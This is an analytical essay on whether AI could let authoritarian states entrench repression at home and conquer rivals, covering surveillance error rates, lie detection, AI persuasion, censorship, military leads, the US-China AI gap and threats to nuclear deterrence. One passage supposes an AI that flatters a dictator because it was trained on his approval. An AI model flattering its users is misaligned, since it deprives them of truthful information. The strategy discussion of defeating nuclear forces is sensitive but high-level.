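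The dilemma is severe because organisers are rare. Suppose 100,000 people in a country of a billion adults, or one in 10,000, are organising against the government. A detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would list 99,000 organisers and about 10 million innocent people, so only about one in a hundred people on the list would be an organiser. If a better detector wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent, it would list about 100,000 innocent people, and roughly half the list would be organisers.

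| Detector | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocents flagged | Organisers as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, lower threshold | 99,900 | 100 | 59 million | 0.2% |
| Original | 99,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 1% |
| Original, higher threshold | 82,500 | 17,500 | 100,000 | 45% |
| Better detector | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 50% |

The rows with a changed threshold assume that the suspicion scores of organisers and innocent people follow bell curves of equal width. With the same detector, the government can cut false flags a hundredfold only by missing another 16,500 organisers. To catch nearly all of the last thousand organisers, it must treat 59 million innocent people as suspects.

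Whether this troubles a dictator depends on what happens to the people on the list. Imprisoning all 10 million would create a great many new enemies. Interviewing each one for two hours would take 20 million hours, which 10,000 officers could do in a year. AI could do a second round of checks even more cheaply. A second test with the same error rates would reduce the 10 million innocents to 100,000 if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. They usually wouldn't be, since a trade unionist who looks like an organiser from her messages will probably look like one from her movements as well. Even so, a government that takes the time to do further checks can make fewer mistakes than it would with a single test.

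Anastasopoulos and Lian expect real governments to swing between the two errors instead, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Beijing judges local officials on stability, so the officials tighten controls and manipulate the figures, and when people protest, Beijing abruptly loosens controls. Their main example is the zero-Covid policy. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the policy. The example lends their claim some support, but the policy was also straining the economy by then, and lockdowns affected everyone, not just people an algorithm had singled out.

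### What could a superintelligence not know?

A superintelligence could reduce both kinds of error at once. It could understand sarcasm and coded language, compare years of a person's behaviour, and notice that someone who bought a loudhailer coaches a football team. If it could also break into most devices, as Amodei fears, organisers could no longer avoid detection by moving from public posts to private chats. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that the dilemma never disappears, but it could shrink a lot. If the system still caught 99 per cent of organisers but wrongly flagged only 0.001 per cent of everyone else, about nine in ten people on the list would be organisers.

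The government would have trouble checking that its detector was this good. It could investigate the people on the list to find out how many were innocent, but it would not know which organisers it had missed, since they would be keeping quiet. It would also have to train the detector mainly on opponents it had already caught, who may differ from the careful ones.

Surveillance can miss opposition that has not formed yet. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot alone, another will join once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the first rioter acts alone and nobody follows. The two crowds differ only in how many rioters one person needs to see before joining, which may not appear in any record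 and which that person may not know. Even an excellent model of each citizen could therefore fail to predict what the crowd will do.

A government could partly make up for this by reacting quickly. The Fujian Police Academy has proposed a system that uses sound sensors, cameras and official reports to detect abnormal gatherings as they form, and alerts the police. The police would not need to know what anyone thinks. If obedient forces could reach any street within minutes, the government could leave many private opinions alone. This would work better against open protest than against a plot among a few people who met in person and behaved normally until the day they acted. It would also require robots nearly everywhere.

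### Could it read minds?

Aschenbrenner's dictator also has near-perfect lie detection, which would let the government uncover hidden views by questioning people directly. Equipment companies already advertise similar technology. At a police exhibition in Beijing in June 2026, they showed cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and even "core motivation", according to Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*. A camera may well be able to measure a pulse, but a fast pulse doesn't show that someone is lying, because innocent people's hearts also beat faster when the police question them.

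Studies of lie detection give little support to such claims. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), pooled experiments with over 24,000 people, who told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine, in *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (2025), tested language models on the same task. In one comparison the AI recognised 86 per cent of lies but only about 20 per cent of truths. It judged most statements to be lies, and on an equal mix of lies and truths it would be right about 53 per cent of the time.

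Polygraphs work better for investigating a specific incident than for screening large numbers of people. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A fairly accurate test, set to catch eight of the spies, would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees, which is the calibration dilemma on a smaller scale.

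Most of these studies used systems far weaker than a superintelligence, so they cannot show that near-perfect lie detection is impossible. Machines might find signals that people miss, perhaps with brain scans. A superintelligence could also check a person's statements against other evidence instead of reading her face. If she says she was at home on Tuesday, her phone, her neighbour's doorbell and her electricity meter may show otherwise. This works for facts that leave traces, but no such record shows whether she would support a coup next year. She could honestly answer that she would not and later change her mind.

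A lie detector can also be useful to a government even if it is inaccurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people censor themselves because they believe the state sees everything. "That perception is a bluff," Anastasopoulos said in the University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”*. Anastasopoulos and Lian hope that the government's opponents will lose their fear once they understand how often the systems fail. But a person who knows that the detector is wrong one time in ten may still stay silent rather than risk being caught, and as the systems improve, the belief that the state sees everything becomes closer to the truth.

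### Can AI make people loyal?

A government that could persuade its people would need to watch fewer of them, and AI is already very good at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donors gave real money, so the effect went beyond survey answers.

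Amodei's worry about AI agents that shape their users' opinions over years is a bit different, because the users might never notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a short version of this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the AI argued openly.

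This is the most direct evidence on Amodei's claim, and it counts against the claim for the models of 2026. It may understate what a state could do. The chatbot could promote its view only when the topic came up, and its users could still hear other views from friends and the news. A dictatorship could put the same message into chatbots, schools and search results for twenty years. On the other hand, opinions about an economic policy are probably easier to change than feelings about a government that has arrested a family member.

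The 21-point effect came from people who were free to disagree, so a ruler who ordered open persuasion for everyone might not get the same result. Citizens who know that the state is listening have a reason to pretend to be convinced. The government would see excellent results but have no good way to tell how many were real.

Censorship is more dependable than propaganda because it does not have to convince anyone. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the exiled Hong Kong activist Nathan Law describes a Chinese system that spans the public and private sectors. Ryan and colleagues found that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell AI censorship platforms to smaller companies, which makes obeying the rules cheaper. A hidden post cannot show discontented people how many others agree with them, and in Granovetter's crowd that knowledge gets the second person to join.

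A government's opponents can also use persuasive AI. China's Ministry of State Security has warned that cheap, human-sounding AI networks could threaten party rule (Cowhig 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Truex notes in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that some people expect chatbots like Claude and ChatGPT to undermine dictatorships. A state that controls the network and the chips can limit access to such AI inside its borders, though probably less well if capable open-weight models can run on an ordinary laptop.

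### Does censorship blind the censor?

Repression worsens the data that a government's AI learns from. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Citizens who expect punishment hide what they think, so the more a regime represses them, the less its AI can learn about them and the worse it performs. The problem should be worst in a crisis, when people start to say things that rarely appear in the AI's data.

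Chinese rules also restrict the data used to train commercial models. Under a 2025 national standard, companies must exclude any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or undesirable", according to Ryan and colleagues. They must also check a sample of at least 4,000 items by hand and find at least 96 per cent of it acceptable. An official who asks such a model why people in his province are angry may get an answer that leaves out the main reasons.

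A government can fix much of this. It can exempt the security services from censorship and train their models on everything the censors delete, which would be an unusually good record of forbidden opinion. It can learn from foreign platforms, where people speak more freely, or use foreign models, as the operators who misused Claude did. It can also deliberately leave some information uncensored. Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese authorities have generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that some scholars think such reports help the central government learn what local officials conceal.

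The government could also use sensors to get around those officials. Every day, AI could compare each county's reported harvest with satellite images and flag counties that report good harvests when their fields are bare. This would be a real improvement on the system that misled Beijing during the Great Leap Forward. But officials would learn which measurements mattered and manage those, as they already do with their stability targets. Sensors also record only what people do, and until people discover that it is safe to stop pretending, a population can look calm by every measure while hiding what it thinks.

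The ruler must also be willing to hear the answer. Human advisers flatter dictators because bad news can end their careers. That reason doesn't apply to an AI, but it may still flatter him if its developers trained it on his approval or were afraid to give him a model that contradicted him. He could order them to build one that tells him the truth, but he would need some way to check that they had.

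## Could an authoritarian state with a lead in AI conquer other countries?

Conquest is harder than repression at home, since the other side also has scientists, factories and weapons. The leading state would have to use its better models to produce research results, turn those results into weapons, and manufacture working weapons in large numbers. Its forces would then have to learn to use the weapons, win the war and hold the territory. Even if we still assume that AI obeys, it speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

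### From research to weapons

AI works fastest on problems it can solve entirely inside a computer. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A computer could check the proof, so nobody had to build or test anything.

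Medicine is at the other extreme. In the same month, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of a lung-scarring drug it had found using AI. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before approval, but the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Adding ten thousand AI agents would not make patients respond to the drug any sooner.

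How quickly a state could use AI to improve its weapons depends on how much of the work is software. Finding flaws in an enemy's software is nearly all computation, and so is improving the program that steers a drone already in service. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, warns that a regime could field new AI capabilities such as autonomous targeting, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the coordination of swarms "in weeks, not years". The claim is plausible for these examples because they are mostly software, but it doesn't apply to new hardware such as a submarine or missile. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015.

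Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to an army going from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, then to supersonic aircraft and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. If a weapon takes ten years to develop, half spent on thinking and half on building and testing, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need five years. To cut the total to one year, it would also have to speed up the building and testing.

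A tenfold speed-up in weapons development isn't impossible. Simulations can replace some tests, and robots could run others day and night. But Aschenbrenner concedes that "many frictions" could slow progress. The Navier–Stokes result is evidence only about the thinking involved, and the speed-up depends at least as much on the rest of the work, such as testing.

### Factories that build factories

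Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that physical production might not stay slow for long. At first, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. They estimate that such an economy could double in size about once a year with current physical technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry to estimate a similar doubling time for a fully automated economy.

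At that pace a short head start becomes a large advantage. If two equal countries each double their output every year and one starts seven months earlier, it will have 1.5 times the other's output for as long as both keep growing at that rate. With a two-year head start, it would have four times as much. If output doubled every month, a seven-month head start would give it 128 times as much. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for even shorter doubling times and whether one country could outgrow the whole world.

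An authoritarian state might lose the race to build the best AI and still win the industrial one. China accounts for roughly 28 per cent of the world's manufacturing, measured by value added, and the United States for about 17 per cent. If automation doubles output every year, the United States would have to start automating eight to nine months before China to match its output. That is slightly longer than the average US lead in AI models in recent years, so China's larger manufacturing base and the US lead in AI roughly cancel out. If only China automated and output elsewhere stayed constant, China would outproduce the rest of the world after about 16 months.

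All of this depends on robots that can do nearly every physical job, and today's robots are a long way from that. They succeed at 12 per cent of real-world tasks, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. A robot factory also needs copper, electricity and machine tools, and the scarcest of these limits how fast production can grow. Other countries would see the new mines and factories in satellite images and would have months to copy them or respond in some other way.

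### The Gulf War comparison

A large supply of better weapons doesn't guarantee an easy victory, but Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the advantage he thinks a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology gives. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to prepare its defences, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. According to Situational Awareness, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks.

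Biddle (1996) had already argued in *Victory Misunderstood* that technology alone could not explain such a result. Some American marines fought in 1960s-design tanks, without the new armour or thermal sights, and lost fewer tanks than the army. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest tanks almost always lost to a skilled opposing force that simulated an enemy with Soviet T-72s, the tank Iraq's best divisions used.

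The Iraqis made serious mistakes. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground, but the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, piled loose sand around theirs. The piles showed each tank's position from thousands of metres away on the flat desert, and American shells went straight through the sand. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming. After weeks of bombing, many crews assumed the first explosions were another air raid and ran for the shelters, leaving their tanks empty.

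Biddle tested his explanation on the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, three troops of American cavalry destroyed a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm, losing one vehicle to Iraqi fire and one to friendly fire. The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had built a detailed simulation of the battle, which let researchers rerun it under different conditions.

| Change to the battle | American vehicles lost |
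|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis have warning | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| Iraqis have warning and dig in properly | almost 50 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans have no thermal sights, and Iraqis have warning | 39 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Americans advance in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both mistakes, the Americans lost over 70 per cent of their vehicles despite having all their technology. When the Iraqis made just one of the mistakes, the Americans again won with few losses. Biddle concluded that errors are far more damaging against advanced weapons than against older ones, but that advanced weapons give much less advantage over an enemy who makes no errors.

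One simulated desert battle is not conclusive, and other scholars emphasised other causes. John Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy*, complained that prominent accounts of the war had almost ignored Iraqi morale. Press, in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for the victory. Still, Biddle's evidence makes the Gulf War a poor guide to what a 20-year lead would achieve against countries such as Japan or the United States, whose forces know how to dig in and post lookouts.

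His findings are less reassuring if the lead is much longer. In the simulation, the better the attacker's technology was, the fewer mistakes the defender could survive. Perhaps no amount of skill would save an army a century behind, just as good trenches would not have saved the cavalry of 1914 from jets.

AI might also supply the skill. Human armies have to train every soldier, whereas a million drones can all run copies of the best piloting software. This would help dictatorships in particular. In *The Dictator's Army*, Caitlin Talmadge (2015) finds that rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty, restrict training and keep units from communicating, and that their armies fight badly as a result. A ruler whose machines could not mutiny would have no reason to do any of this, so his forces would be more dangerous to other countries.

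China's army may have drawn a different lesson from the 1991 Gulf War. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), the army's documents mention the need for better personnel but emphasise joint operations and a technological revolution in warfare. An army that believes technology decides wars might invest in AI early, but it might also overestimate AI and start a war it loses.

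### How much is a lead worth?

If a century of military progress takes ten years, each year of lead is worth ten years of technology. A two-year lead would then match the low end of the gap that Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. A two-month lead would be worth less than two years of technology, which is less than the normal difference between many modern armies. If slow testing and construction stretch the century of progress over thirty years, all these gaps shrink to a third of their size.

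| Lead in AI | Technological gap if a century of progress takes 10 years | Gap if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
| 7 months | 5.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 6.7 years |

These figures compare each side's newest designs, but armies fight mostly with what they already own. An army that replaces a tenth of its equipment each year would replace only a fifth of it during a two-year lead, unless automated factories could build a new force from scratch. If both countries need three years to turn a design into a weapon, the gap between their newest weapons stays the same, but the weaker country has those three years to find out what is coming, steal the design or develop a defence.

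A lead also shrinks as technology spreads. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Armies usually take much longer to absorb a technology than companies take to copy it. Michael Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a military innovation spreads slowly when it is expensive and forces an army to reorganise. In 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, many with thicker armour, but Germany had concentrated its tanks in divisions with good radios, and France fell in six weeks.

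Slow adoption can hurt the leader as much as the follower. A country with the best models might lose to one that put slightly worse models to better use. Anthropic's paper describes such a future, in which Chinese models are a few months behind but the government and army adopt them faster. An automated army would probably adopt new methods faster than a human one, because it can install an update overnight. But that army would first have to be built, and officers who expect to lose their commands may be slow to help.

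Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if the leading state used superhuman hackers to shut down the other side's forces and small swarms of drones to threaten to kill its leaders and their families. This is the strongest case for a short lead being enough, because hacking avoids most of the physical delays of building new tanks or missiles. But the attack would have to work almost everywhere at once, against a country whose own AI was only months behind and could search for the same flaws. Any units that kept working could fight back, and if they had nuclear weapons, they might destroy the attacker even if the attack had otherwise succeeded.

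### Who is ahead in late 2026?

The United States currently leads in AI, so China would first have to catch up. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind.

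In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world, but by mid-September newer models, all American, had pushed it down to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

The size of the gap depends heavily on how one measures it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) estimates how long ago the best American model was as good as Kimi K3. The estimate is about a month and a half on Artificial Analysis' index, which is weighted towards coding and office work, and between 4.4 and 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, which accounts for each test's difficulty. Another measure is how long China will take to match the best American model. scaling01 projects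 that Moonshot will equal Claude Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after Anthropic released it to selected partners in April 2026.

Caixin Global reports Stanford's figure for the gap as 2.7 per cent, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts it at around 3 per cent. Neither figure can be converted into months, because a small difference in score near the top of a test can take a long time to close. Volz and Metz's *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (2026) reports that Western experts generally estimate a gap of around six months. Even at Aschenbrenner's pace, a six-month lead would equal only five years of progress in military technology.

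General scores may also not reflect the abilities that matter most in a war. Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But British and American government testers found the model "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

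The gap in chips is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei's chips would provide only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China could probably make enough slightly older chips within a few years, but so far his prediction looks wrong. Fewer chips mean fewer copies of a model. Even if China had an equally good model, the United States could put many more artificial researchers to work on weapons.

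Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting American chips in other countries and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for renting large amounts of computing power in this way. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The sources also said that its rival Z.AI had missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* takes a similar view. It is too early to know how well the licensing rule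 will work.

In its May paper, Anthropic called for controls of this kind. It argued that tighter rules on chips and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Without them, it expected the United States and China to be about level. Anthropic would benefit from these policies because it competes with the Chinese companies they would slow down and wants Washington to promote American AI abroad. This is a reason to be cautious about its forecasts, but the accounts from inside the Chinese companies support its view that chips and distillation matter a great deal.

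China leads in most of the physical inputs. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in American factories. Chinese shipyards build more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, and American yards build well under 1 per cent.

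The length of a war would probably determine which of these gaps decides it. Models and chips would matter most in the first days, when each side fights with the weapons it has and tries to disable the other's networks. In a long war, the side that can replace its losses has the advantage. Ukraine alone made around two million drones in 2024. China's shortage of chips would matter less in this kind of war, because the small models that steer drones need far less computing power than the large ones that design them.

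A China that overtook the United States in AI and kept its industrial advantage would therefore be much more dangerous than a China with only one of those advantages. As of late 2026, it has only the industrial one.

### Holding the territory

Conquest also means controlling the defeated country afterwards. In 2003 the United States and its allies took Baghdad in three weeks with a much smaller force than in 1991. American troops then stayed for more than eight years, and about 4,500 of them died.

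James Quinlivan found in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) that governments facing serious resistance, as in Malaya and Northern Ireland, had needed about 20 soldiers or police officers per 1,000 inhabitants. At this rate China, which has about 2 million active soldiers, would need about 460,000 people to hold Taiwan and nearly 7 million to hold the United States.

Robots could change this calculation more than any other. Enough robots to occupy the United States would cost about $140 billion, excluding electricity and repairs, at MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2025 price and if each robot worked the hours of five people. This again assumes robots that can do police work, which nobody has yet. Surveillance would also work less well at first, because the occupier would lack the identity records, informers and street cameras it has at home.

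A brutal occupier may need fewer forces than these figures suggest. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that ruthless conquerors such as Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from modern industrial countries, partly because most people there depended on jobs and supplies that the occupier controlled. A conqueror might also leave a local government in place and threaten to destroy it if it disobeyed. The conqueror would then hardly need to occupy the country.

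### Would it want to?

Most of Aschenbrenner's evidence for his fears about the CCP concerns how it treats people under its own rule: the deaths under Mao, the detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the surveillance of ordinary citizens. Repression at home is weak evidence of plans for conquest abroad. Enver Hoxha's Albania was one of the most repressive states in Europe, and it isolated itself from its neighbours. Saddam Hussein's Iraq was also extremely repressive, and it invaded two of its neighbours. Britain acquired much of its empire while it was becoming more liberal at home.

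Repression removes one obstacle to war, public opposition. Russian police arrested thousands of people who protested against the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the war went on. But a government that can ignore such opposition doesn't necessarily want to go to war.

Democracies have very rarely fought one another, but dictatorships vary widely in how often they start conflicts. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Jessica Weeks (2012) classified dictatorships by whether anyone inside the regime could punish the leader and whether those people were soldiers or civilians. Civilian regimes whose elites could hold the leader to account started no more conflicts than democracies did, while military juntas and personal dictatorships started more. Weeks argues that officers are more likely to see force as a solution, and that nobody can restrain a personal dictator, who may have reached power because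 he was unusually willing to use violence.

China after Mao was close to the restrained civilian type. It has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, although it has clashed with India and put military pressure on its neighbours in the South China Sea. Under Xi Jinping, who abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, it has moved towards personal rule. Weeks' theory implies that this shift has made China more likely to start a conflict than it was twenty years ago.

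China's stated territorial aims are also much narrower than world conquest. It claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force, which Aschenbrenner cites as evidence of the threat. This is good evidence that China might attack Taiwan if it had superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that it would try to conquer Japan or the United States, where it has no comparable claim.

Past restraint may not reliably predict what a government would do with superintelligence, because earlier Chinese leaders had no prospect of conquering a major power without heavy losses. But a country whose automated factories doubled its output every year would have less to gain from seizing another country's industry. It might still attack out of fear that a rival was about to overtake it.

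The AI itself could also change the ruler's intentions. In Weeks' civilian dictatorships, colleagues restrain the leader. An obedient automated army would make him safe from his own party, which would remove that restraint and could turn a fairly cautious regime into one of the kinds that start more wars.

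## Could AI defeat a country that has nuclear weapons?

A ruler whom nobody at home can restrain would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has ever conquered one of them. Their main protection is a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could then be fired back. An invader that expects to lose its own cities has little reason to attack, even if it would win the battles.

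A second-strike force can be small, as long as no enemy can destroy all of it at once. The United States divides its weapons between underground silos, bombers and submarines, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also keep missiles on lorries that move between hiding places. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, described three ways to defeat such a force. An attacker can destroy every weapon before anyone fires it (what strategists call a "splendid first strike"), disable the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

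Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make all of this possible. In Situational Awareness, he imagines sensors that find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sneak in and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest target. Radar and light barely penetrate seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for the boats, which are extremely quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other.

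AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, such as sonar, magnetic detectors that respond to a steel hull, and radar satellites that look for a wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues in detail that this could work. Satellites with radar and lasers would sweep the oceans, and underwater drones would follow each submarine detected. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, making such a search affordable.

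The lasers reach only about 200 metres down and need clear weather, and most of today's underwater drones can't chase a submarine for long. The defender can also interfere cheaply by jamming the sensors, attacking the drones, or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so the attacker can't let any submarine escape.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so analysts have pictures to train software on, and American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than people can examine. The attacker doesn't need an exact position, because it could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. Ten minutes after the last sighting, a launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square kilometres. Doubling its speed quadruples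 that area. The defender can also hang nets over roads and send out dummy lorries without advanced technology.

In the Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that hiding nuclear weapons and hardening their shelters are both becoming less effective. They write that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and that better guidance had raised this to about 90 per cent by 2017. In 1991 the coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but American forces now have better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors to look for such weapons. Lieber and Press add that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War.

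They expect that the strongest nuclear powers can keep their forces safe and that weaker ones will struggle to. Most of this evidence concerns an American attack on another country, whereas Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese attack on the United States. Soviet submarines had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy could listen for them, but America's 14 missile submarines can sail straight into the open Atlantic or Pacific. Britain is much more exposed, since it may have only one of its four missile submarines on patrol.

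### Sabotage by small drones

Drones have already damaged nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones deep into Russia on lorries and attacked bombers at several airfields. But bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of a nuclear arsenal to hit.

Size is the main limit on Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones. The Black Hornet, a 33-gram drone that several armies use for scouting, flies for only about 25 minutes, so someone would have to bring drones like it close to each site. They could not reach a submarine on patrol. Each could carry only a few grams of explosive, while the door of an American missile silo weighs about 100 tonnes. Guards could also keep many of them out with fine mesh and sealed doors.

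A more promising plan would be to jam the machinery that launches the missiles, which takes much less force than destroying them. Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that this probably wouldn't work everywhere and could leave the victim with dozens of warheads to fire.

### Hacking the command system

A country's surviving nuclear weapons may not matter if the order to fire never reaches them. In the United States, more than 150 systems detect attacks, connect leaders and pass on their orders. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that new technology has made such systems in particular less likely to survive an attack. Militaries already use hacking in their operations. According to *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the US government has acknowledged using it against Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and against Venezuela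 in January 2026.

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, but also the hardest to assess. Nuclear powers run several separate networks on different software, and some equipment isn't digital. The attacker has to stay inside these networks undetected, perhaps for months, and can't test its malware on the real target because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war.

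A country can guard against the loss of its leaders by arranging for retaliation in advance. Each British missile submarine carries sealed instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Such arrangements make it pointless to kill the leaders or cut them off, but they also make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake.

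### Missile defence

A missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time the defence has to detect the launch, track possibly hundreds of warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and hit them. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's.

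Pimpale argues that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles wins the arms race. AI could reverse that advantage if it cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could then stop the missiles that a first strike had missed.

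That calculation assumes one interceptor for each missile. But nearly all interceptors in low orbit are over some other part of the world when a missile takes off. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 1,600 per missile. Even at $100,000 per interceptor, the defence would have to spend $160 million for every $1 million missile. An American submarine carries up to 20 missiles, so on the same assumptions a single submarine could overwhelm 30,000 interceptors. Faster interceptors would each cover more ground, so fewer would be needed, but the number per missile would have to fall by a factor of 160 for the defence to spend no more than the attacker.

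The tenfold saving is also doubtful. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would still be a third to a half of today's level. To bring them down to a tenth, AI would also have to cut production costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. This is possible, since Pimpale does expect cheaper components and less office work in production.

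Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and a state could smuggle a bomb into a port.

### How reliable would a first strike have to be?

Suppose a country has 300 warheads, roughly as many as France, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that none survives is about 5 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300). On average three warheads survive, enough to destroy three cities. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of destroying each one (0.95 to the power of 1/300).

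However, warheads that share a submarine sink together, so the number of separate targets matters more than the number of warheads.

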